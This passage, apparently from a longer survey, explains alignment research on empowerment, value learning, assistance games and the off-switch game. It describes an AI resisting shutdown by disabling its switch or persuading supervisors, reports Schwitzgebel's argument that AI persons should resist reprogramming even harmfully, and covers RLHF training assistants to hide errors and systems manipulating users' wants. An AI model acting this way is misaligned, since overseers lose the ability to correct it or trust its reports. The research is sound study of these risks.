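*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that works in more complex settings. It measures effective empowerment, which is based on what the person actually does instead of the best case. If 8 rooms are open and someone goes to the kitchen half the time and the library the other half, their effective empowerment is 1 bit, but it would be 0 if they always went to the kitchen.

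They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated player trained to imitate people. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the player's reward | The 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

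In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the player to put an onion in an empty pot before adding another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the player's lead instead of finishing the quickest dish. The experiment included no real people, who may be harder to follow.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to programming assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained an assistant to write predictable code and then stop, because a person who types predictable code is making no real choice. They cut finished programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of what came next. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the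 total probability is 0.91 after three pieces and 0.55 after four, so the assistant writes three and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained version of the same model that could write up to 20 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. However, its suggestions were fewer and about half as long, so people may just have liked being interrupted less. In tests with simulated programmers, the trained assistant also led to more correct programs than an untrained one limited to 10 tokens, so brevity doesn't explain everything. The study with people also used a much looser threshold, of about 6%, at which an assistant can write well past the first real decision. All the tasks were programming puzzles.

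### Options nobody wants

Counting options gives a broom cupboard the same value as a bedroom. Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on a person's average expected reward, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that what people might want is spread evenly over every possible state of the world. The actual spread is far from even, and without this assumption an assistant can add many options that help nobody.

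An assistant that maximises people's options can also oppose choices that close off other choices, as most important ones do. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have far fewer places to go on holiday. The assistant would have a reason to discourage them.

The business plan has the same structure. Suppose the user's savings let them do 16 different things, or 4 bits. If the business succeeds, they will have 64 options, or 6 bits, and if it fails, they will have 4 options, or 2 bits. With a 20% chance of success, the expected empowerment after starting is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 bits. The assistant would get a higher score by keeping the user from starting, which is the interference that a respect target should rule out. Designers could give more weight to options the user cares about, but the assistant would then have to find out what those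 are.

### Options that cost someone else theirs

An assistant can also give one person control by taking it from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and boxes. They generated 400 layouts and trained the assistant to serve only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left them with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would.

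| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, when it raised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they came near the user, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since its calculations allowed for a bystander who moved at random. It still caused harm, sometimes by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander began the game trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

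An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander. The change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. A sum also weights both people equally, which is not the only option. The user's spouse, for example, might reasonably want more than an equal say over their own savings.

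### Influence that removes no option

A person's options can stay the same while someone else decides which one they take. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, gives the example of an AI that doesn't want to be switched off. It could disable the off switch or talk its supervisor out of wanting to use it. Disabling the switch removes an option, but after being persuaded, the supervisor can still either press the switch or leave it, which is the same 1 bit of choice.

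Effective empowerment does change with the conversation, but it doesn't distinguish persuasion from good advice. If the user is equally likely to start the business or drop it, their effective empowerment is 1 bit. If honest evidence then makes them 90% likely to drop it, their effective empowerment falls to about 0.47 bits. A lie that had the same effect would lower it by the same amount. An assistant that maximised this measure might therefore keep the user undecided for as long as it could.

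Byrnes doubts that a better formula will fix this. He argues that people think of a choice as someone's own when it starts with that person's free will, which they picture as having no earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and call it manipulation. But every wish has earlier causes, in biology, upbringing and circumstances. The better a machine could predict people, the less meaningful it would find the question of whether a choice was really theirs. It might see a person the way someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks, as something that responds to pushes and not as something that expresses itself.

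Byrnes tries several definitions that avoid free will. One compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but true information also changes what people want. Another compares it with what they would want after ideal reflection. That may have no single answer, and Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at it. A third approach is to make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes likes this one best but rejects it for his purposes, because he wants an AI that can explain difficult ideas, and he thinks it could not do that without caring whether people came to understand them.

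Byrnes also reads Cannell as suggesting that an AI might learn to guard its own goals and then extend the same protection to people. Byrnes thinks the two cases differ too much for this to work. An AI that wants paperclips would resist changes to that wish, as the bridge-building AI did. People often don't yet know what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because it interferes with finding out.

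A rule against lying can still make sense for a machine that understands people perfectly, so the argument about prediction proves less than it seems to. A doctor may know that a patient will accept an operation whether she explains the risks truthfully or lies about them. Both decisions have causes, and she can predict both, but only the second depends on a false belief that she created. One reader of Byrnes's essay similarly defined deception without mentioning free will, as spreading falsehoods that predictably lead someone to act for the deceiver's ends.

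It is much harder to say what counts as manipulation when the assistant says only true things. Suppose the assistant knows the user will drop the business if they hear the failure rate first, and will go ahead if they first hear about a successful competitor. Both are true and relevant, and the assistant has to start with something. Less capable advisers don't face this problem because they can't foresee the effect of the order. The assistant could ask which order the user would choose if they knew the effect of each, but that is a form of informed approval. Indifference may also work better here than Byrnes allows, because the assistant can care whether the user understands the failure rate without caring whether the business opens.

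### Respect and obedience

LeCun's guardrail of submission would make an AI obey people, and an AI that is unsure what people want may defer to them to avoid mistakes. Respect requires less than obedience in one way, because an AI can leave a decision to someone without helping to carry it out. But respect also rules out some things that obedience allows. An obedient AI could forge a reference for a bank if its user asked, which would deprive the bank of an informed decision. It could also obey every order while steering the user towards orders that are easy to follow.

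Complete deference also raises a moral problem if the AI itself matters morally. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025) discusses Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara has humanlike intelligence and feelings, lives entirely for the girl she serves, and is content. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to build her because she can't value herself as an equal. He argues that any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression. A safe and aligned AI, in his sense, can't do either, so he concludes that no AI with that standing should be safe and aligned.

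The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended AI servants by comparing them to people who freely choose modest jobs. Schwitzgebel replies with the example of a custodian who has worked at his university since the 1980s and likes his job, his books and his motorcycle. He serves others without putting their interests above his own, and he would leave if the job became bad enough. A soldier who dies to save a child may be admirable, but dying to spare a friend a 5% risk of death would be a mistake. Schwitzgebel argues that a fully safe and aligned AI would have to make even the second sacrifice.

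The objection applies only to a system that has moral standing, and Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, will probably not be persuaded. Recognition respect, which Darwall distinguished from esteem, gives Schwitzgebel's view some support. If an AI must give proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, it would be odd for it to exempt itself when it is a person too.

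Schwitzgebel's alternative is dangerous, though. He thinks AI persons should be inclined to resist being reprogrammed or shut down, by harmful means if the situation warrants it. An AI with badly mistaken goals could easily decide that its situation warranted harm, and people would then lose their best chance to correct it. Schwitzgebel takes such risks seriously and would allow an exception if humanity's survival depended on it. He also suggests avoiding the problem by not building such persons at all, and making an AI safe and aligned only if its designers know that it lacks humanlike standing. He doesn't expect anyone to settle within twenty years which systems have that standing, so developers would have to stay well away from doubtful cases.

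### Leaving the decision to the user

An assistant with a respect target tells the user that the business will probably fail, how sure it is and why. It also mentions the evidence on the other side, and it doesn't exaggerate the risk to get its way. It then leaves the decision to the user. It doesn't write to the bank, delay the paperwork or bring the subject up every morning. If the user goes ahead, it can help make the plan less likely to fail, but it won't inflate the sales figures in the loan application or help hide the plan from the spouse, because the bank and the spouse have their own decisions to make.

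Some users ask the assistant to choose for them because they would rather not decide. That request is also a choice, and an assistant that kept handing the question back would be ignoring it. The assistant therefore has to work out which decisions the user wants to keep and which they would gladly give away, and it can't learn this from boundaries or a count of options.

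## How an AI can learn what people value

An assistant that leaves decisions to its user still has to find out which decisions the user wants to keep and what the user hopes to get from them. Value learning addresses this problem. Its main forms differ in the evidence they use and in what the AI does while it is unsure.

### An agent with many possible goals

Most designs give an agent one utility function. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent that considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability. Let *h* be a complete history of what the agent sees and does, past and future, and let U be one of the possible utility functions. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

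Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h).

The agent considers each way the future could go if it took a particular action. For each future, it works out how probable each utility function would be, given everything it would have seen by then. It averages the functions' scores for that future using those probabilities, then weights this average by how likely the future is.

The essay *value learners and wireheading* uses the example of a drone that can bring a sandwich to a customer's workplace or home. Suppose the drone estimates a 60% chance that the customer wants it at work, and that the right delivery is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Flying straight to the workplace is worth 0.6. If the drone first checks the customer's calendar, it will learn where to deliver the sandwich, and if the delay reduces the value by 0.1, this plan is worth 0.9. The drone therefore checks the calendar, although nobody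 told it to seek information. If the delay reduced the value by 0.5, the drone would fly straight to the workplace.

Anything the agent observes can count as evidence, but only through P(U | h), the rule that connects observations with utility functions. The designers have to supply that rule. If it treated the customer's last delivery address as conclusive, the drone would ignore the calendar.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

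One way an AI can learn what people value is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses their behaviour as evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it, whereas Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started with behaviour assumed to be optimal and looked for the reward it would maximise. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action then scores the same.

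Later versions assume that people are only roughly rational and use probabilities to rank the candidates. If θ stands for what the person wants, and Q(a; θ) for how good action *a* is for someone who wants it, the chance that the person picks *a* is proportional to

e^(β × Q(a; θ)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. Bayes' rule then updates the AI's estimate:

P(θ | a) is proportional to P(a | θ) × P(θ).

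Suppose the assistant thinks the user with the business plan is equally likely to want mainly income or mainly independence. It then learns that the user recently turned down a well-paid job. Accepting the job was 2 units better than declining it for someone who wants income, and 1 unit worse for someone who wants independence. With β = 1, the first person would decline 12% of the time and the second 73%, so the probability that the user wants independence rises from 50% to 86%. With β = 3, it rises to 99.7%, and with β = 0, which means the user chooses at random, it stays at 50%. The conclusion depends heavily on how rational the assistant assumes the user is.

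Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning alone. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning could learn that coffee is rewarding and start to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot a permanent goal of increasing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the method assumes people act as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and let the robot try, and the robot would ask what the buttons do.

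### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two results than to demonstrate a good one. The reward models used in RLHF learn from such comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same method for agents, where people compare short clips of the agents' behaviour.

Using the Bradley–Terry formula, training looks for the scores *r* that make the recorded choices most probable. These are the scores that give the highest total, over all comparisons, of

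ln [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) ].

The result is a single score for each answer, with no record of how much evidence supports it. The gap between two scores is the same whether raters prefer answer A to answer B in 6 comparisons out of 10 or in 600 out of 1,000. But if we assume beforehand that every split of opinion is equally likely, 10 comparisons leave a 27% chance that most raters would prefer B, while 1,000 leave almost none. A language model trained against the scores behaves the same way in both cases, because the training gives it no measure of uncertainty.

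Reward models learn from evidence about what people value, but ordinary RLHF then uses the learned score as the goal. A value learner would treat a rating only as evidence about the goal.

Suppose the user can't tell that the flattering report on the business plan leaves out the weak sales figures, and rates it 9 out of 10. An approval maximiser has achieved its aim. A value learner compares how likely a 9 would be if the report had served the user well with how likely it would be if the report had served the user badly. Since the user could not see the omission, a 9 was equally likely either way. The assistant therefore learns nothing from the rating, and if it thought there was a 50% chance that the report was good for the user, it still does. Now suppose that the user had seen the figures, and would give a 9 to 80% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. The same rating would then raise the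 estimate to 80%.

A value learner therefore has no reason to hide things to get better ratings, provided it understands how the ratings are produced. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning uses a similar idea, with reward as the evidence of what people value.

An AI can treat even a reward that designers write by hand as evidence of what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method called inverse reward design, in which the AI infers what the designers wanted from the reward they wrote and the situation they had in mind. In Hanoi, such an AI would take the bounty on rat tails as a sign that the government wanted fewer rats. The government had in mind a city where nobody yet bred rats, so the AI would be much less confident that it wanted to pay for tails from a rat farm.

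### Assistance games

An assistance game includes the person as a second player who can teach, answer and correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the machine take actions in the same world and receive exactly the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Together they try to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ × R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) ],

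where *s* is the state of the world at time *t*, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, θ is what the human wants, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. Everything the person does is evidence, including a question, a correction or a deliberately clumsy demonstration.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

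Suppose that θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. If they act as if they were alone, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1 unit, but the robot infers that they have almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. By giving up 0.04 on their own choice, the person gives the robot information that makes its choice worth 3.2 more.

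In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a reward. Teaching and learning both raise it, so neither needs a separate reward. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Woodward and colleagues found that neural networks trained in such a game learned on their own to share information, seek it and answer questions.

A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot uses inverse reinforcement learning and initially assigns A probability *b*.

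If the person places a block at the side, that was certain under A and had a 50% chance under B. The robot's new probability for A is therefore

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If *b* starts at 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, and the robot finishes shape B. If the person places the block on top, the robot also finishes shape B. Whenever *b* starts below one third, a person who wants A has no move that will get it, however rational the robot believes them to be.

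Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person chooses moves partly for what they communicate. Someone who wanted B could have made that obvious by placing the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants A. It can then learn the goal from one move, whatever it believed at first. Earlier researchers had warned that such a robot may misread people who aren't trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. Their proof covers only games in which the person has a distinct action available for each goal, and they tested the approach only with blocks.

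### The off switch

Uncertainty about people's goals can also give a machine a reason to let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three choices. It can bypass human control and act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer to a person. If it defers, it tells the person what it plans to do, and they either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

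Suppose that the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A person who judges perfectly will allow the act when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,

so the robot leaves the switch alone. It has no built-in rule about obedience. It expects the person to press the switch only when the act would do harm, and it doesn't want to do harm.

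People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. A robot facing a less reliable judge would disable the switch and act.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. If the act is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e.

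| Probability that the act is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

As long as *p* is at least 0.5, deferring is better than acting exactly when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The robot therefore defers only when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. People would sometimes want this limit on deference. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

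The rule is simple because the possible gain and loss are equal. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −10, a robot that was 95% sure the act was good would get 4.5 on average by acting and 9.5 − 14.5e by deferring. It would still defer to a person who was wrong about a third of the time. A robot that knows how much harm it could do therefore has more reason to leave the switch alone.

Mistakes are also less likely when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows an act worth U with probability

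1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, and a larger β means a worse judge. With β = 5 and stakes of 10 either way, the person is wrong 12% of the time, and deferring is worth 4.8. With stakes of 1, the person is wrong 45% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.15 and acting 0.2, so the robot would not trouble the person with it.

A robot that is certain what people want gains nothing by deferring to them, and does worse by deferring if they ever make mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm with other models of human error that an AI must be uncertain about the person's utility for it to leave the off switch alone. This uncertainty isn't sufficient, because the AI may still not defer to a person whose judgment is unreliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game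 for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Solving an assistance game means planning over everything the person might want and everything they might do, which is very hard to compute. Most earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a world based on the video game Minecraft, with ten types of block and a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change.

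A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. The assistant's first guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might score higher by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

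AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The system uses these predictions to search through possible futures, much as AlphaZero does in chess. It can therefore dig a foundation early, when it has little evidence about the house, and leave the decorations until it has more.

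The training also needs a simulated person, and the assistant will be poor if the simulation is. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Those that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and were bad at predicting what real people would do. The researchers chose one that combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded.

They then compared the resulting assistant with two trained in more familiar ways. The first learned to continue what a player was doing, like a program that completes code. The second was the same system after further training to imitate an expert helper. All three worked with the simulated player on houses they had not seen in training.

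| Assistant | Building actions by the player | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Continues what the player is doing | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built a house on their own, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself.

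The comparison leaves out full RLHF, which the researchers thought would be hard to apply because a rater can't easily say whether one step to the left is better than one step up. So the experiment doesn't establish that assistance games produce better assistants than RLHF. A house is also an unusually convenient goal because it has an exact blueprint, which the player knows from the start and the assistant cannot change. The training used a large collection of these blueprints, and nobody has a similar collection of what people want from their lives.

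### Newer theory, and assistants that ask

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient methods with a performance guarantee for assistance games that repeat many times. The person and the assistant each learn separately, and over time their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which is an open question.

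The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the guarantee requires that the changes don't depend on what the assistant has done. It therefore doesn't cover the reader whom a recommendation system led from long novels to short clips. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when the changes do depend on the assistant's past actions.

Other recent work applies the idea to language models, where the most useful action is often a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then imagines the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if

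(expected value of acting after the answer) − (cost of asking and answering) > (value of acting now).

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less often when users could easily correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, generally asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to write a better answer and not to consider whether a question would help.

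Language models simulated all of REVOIR's users, and simulated users can be too helpful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), researchers rewarded an assistant for how much it learned about a hidden goal. The assistant found that it could just ask whether the user had anything to add, and the simulated user would reveal the next part of the goal. This earned a high reward in training but failed in harder cases that required precise questions, so the researchers had to train against a stricter simulated user.

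*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses simulated users who can run out of patience. The assistant has to recover details that the researchers removed from a full description of an image, so they can check exactly how much it has learned. They also tested the trained assistant with real people.

Language models are still unreliable at working out unstated goals, even simple ones. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested models on scenarios such as a user telling a robot to put one block on another, while also wanting a second pair stacked and a fifth block held. The models had mixed success at naming all the goals, possibly because they added goals the user didn't have. In a real assistant, adding a goal could be worse than missing one.

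### Asking before judging the plan

A value-learning assistant would ask the user what they want from the business before judging the plan. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance the user mainly wants income, a 30% chance they want independence, and a 20% chance they want the satisfaction of having tried. It can recommend dropping the plan, starting with a small trial, or going ahead in full. The table shows how much each recommendation would be worth to the user.

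| Recommendation | If they want income | If they want independence | If they want to have tried | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the plan | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Start with a small trial | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Go ahead in full | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2.8 |

Without asking, the assistant would recommend the trial, for an average of 5.7. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, it can make the best recommendation in each case, which is worth

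0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.4.

The question is therefore worth 1.7, and the assistant should ask it unless the trouble of answering would outweigh that benefit to the user. It doesn't need to ask whether to mention the weak sales figures, because the user needs to know about them in all three cases.

A user's answer about what matters to them is evidence too. They might say "income" because it sounds sensible, although they recently turned down a well-paid job. The assistant could point this out and ask again. If the user looks disappointed on hearing the sales figures, the assistant can infer that the news was unwelcome, but that is a poor reason to think they would rather not have known.

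The off-switch calculation is less reassuring if the assistant can write to the bank. While it is unsure whether stopping the loan would be good for the user, it has a reason to ask them first. But if the stakes are equal either way and it becomes 95% sure that stopping the loan would be good, it will leave the decision to the user only if it expects them to be wrong less than 5% of the time, which it probably won't expect of someone who loves the plan. The user's independence is then safe only if the assistant has also learned how much they value making the decision themselves.

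## Where value learning meets the same difficulties

An assistant that learns values will protect its user's independence only if it learns how much the user cares about being independent. Several results show limits on what an AI can learn from evidence about what people care about. Most of these limits also apply to the goals of approval, care and respect, and some affect those goals more.

### Behaviour does not determine values

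To infer a goal from behaviour, an AI needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. If *p* is the planner, R the goal and π the resulting behaviour, then

p(R) = π.

Even an AI that knows π perfectly still has to split it into *p* and R, and many splits fit. A rational person who wants money picks whatever earns the most. An anti-rational person always picks what is worst for their own goal, so if they want to lose money, they act the same way. More observation can't tell them apart, because they make the same choice in every situation.

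The formula for roughly rational choice has the same gap, because it depends only on β × Q, where β is the person's reliability and Q is how good the action is for their goal. Changing the signs of both β and Q leaves the product unchanged. When the user with the business plan turned down a well-paid job, an assistant that assumed β = 1 became 86% sure that they wanted independence rather than income. If it had assumed β = −1, the same refusal would have lowered that probability from 50% to 23%.

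Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the goal takes only a few extra instructions, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, a person's only goal is to do exactly what they do at each moment, so nobody ever makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that an explanation people would accept is longer because it has to describe how strongly each bias affects a person.

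They illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, if they knew what each step referred to.

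People work out one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that designers will have to give an AI similar ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of limited time and thought. A hasty choice then counts for less than one made after long deliberation, and a failed plan can still reveal what someone was trying to do. This assumption excludes the anti-rational person, who uses thought to defeat their own goal. Designers still have to supply it themselves rather than learn it from the evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice.

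Some simple targets avoid the problem. An AI can observe a rating without a theory of the rater's mind, and it can count someone's options without knowing which one they want. Informed approval doesn't, because the AI must work out what the person would say if they made no mistakes.

Care is the goal most exposed to this difficulty, since an AI that looks after people has to decide which of their choices are errors. If a user's own financial decisions achieve 70% of what perfect decisions would, an AI that aims only for the best result gains the other 30% by deciding for them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value-learning AI would likewise take control away from an irrational person if it served their preferences as well as possible. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include self-determination, which a respect target would add.

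### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation can leave the same blank log as no attempt.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 because they will discover it later, and no attempt 0. If the user thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, they value it at −3 and prefer it to an error message. RLHF then trains the assistant to hide its errors. The error message would get the better rating only if the user were more than 83% sure that a blank log meant a hidden failure.

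Suspicious users cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log, which the user would rather not read. If the user takes silence to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce the log. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors deceptive inflation and displaying work needlessly overjustification. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any best-rated behaviour that isn't actually the best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

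A value learner can allow for what the rater was able to see. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that modelled the rater's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings still fitted more than one goal. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater minds the suppression. The method also requires knowing what each rater would infer from a blank log. If the ratings are otherwise enough to identify the goal, small mistakes about those inferences cause only small errors.

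An approval maximiser succeeds when it hides the error. A value learner with a good model of the user at least remains unsure, and can ask. Hiding the error clearly fails a respect target, because the user can't decide what to do about a failure they don't know about. But if engineers teach respect through the same ratings, the assistant will learn to do what looks respectful in the log.

### Wants that the AI can change

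So far the person's wants have stayed the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI should do when those wants change and the AI is one of the causes. In their opening example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier and current wishes. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may do even better by soothing her worries about her health until she is content with a bad diet.

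In another example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first rates this −100. The first exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, two exposures add up to 0 and three to +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts, and each has a serious flaw. If the system goes by Bob's final judgement, which is a form of later approval, it has a reason to convert him even in a single step. Going by his initial judgement protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one and bring him back if he begins to doubt. Hibbard's last design has this weakness because it used ratings from people as they were at the start.

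Relying on a person's initial judgement can also lead an AI to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The AI encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, but the AI keeps urging him on because it is still following the ambition he had before he tried it.

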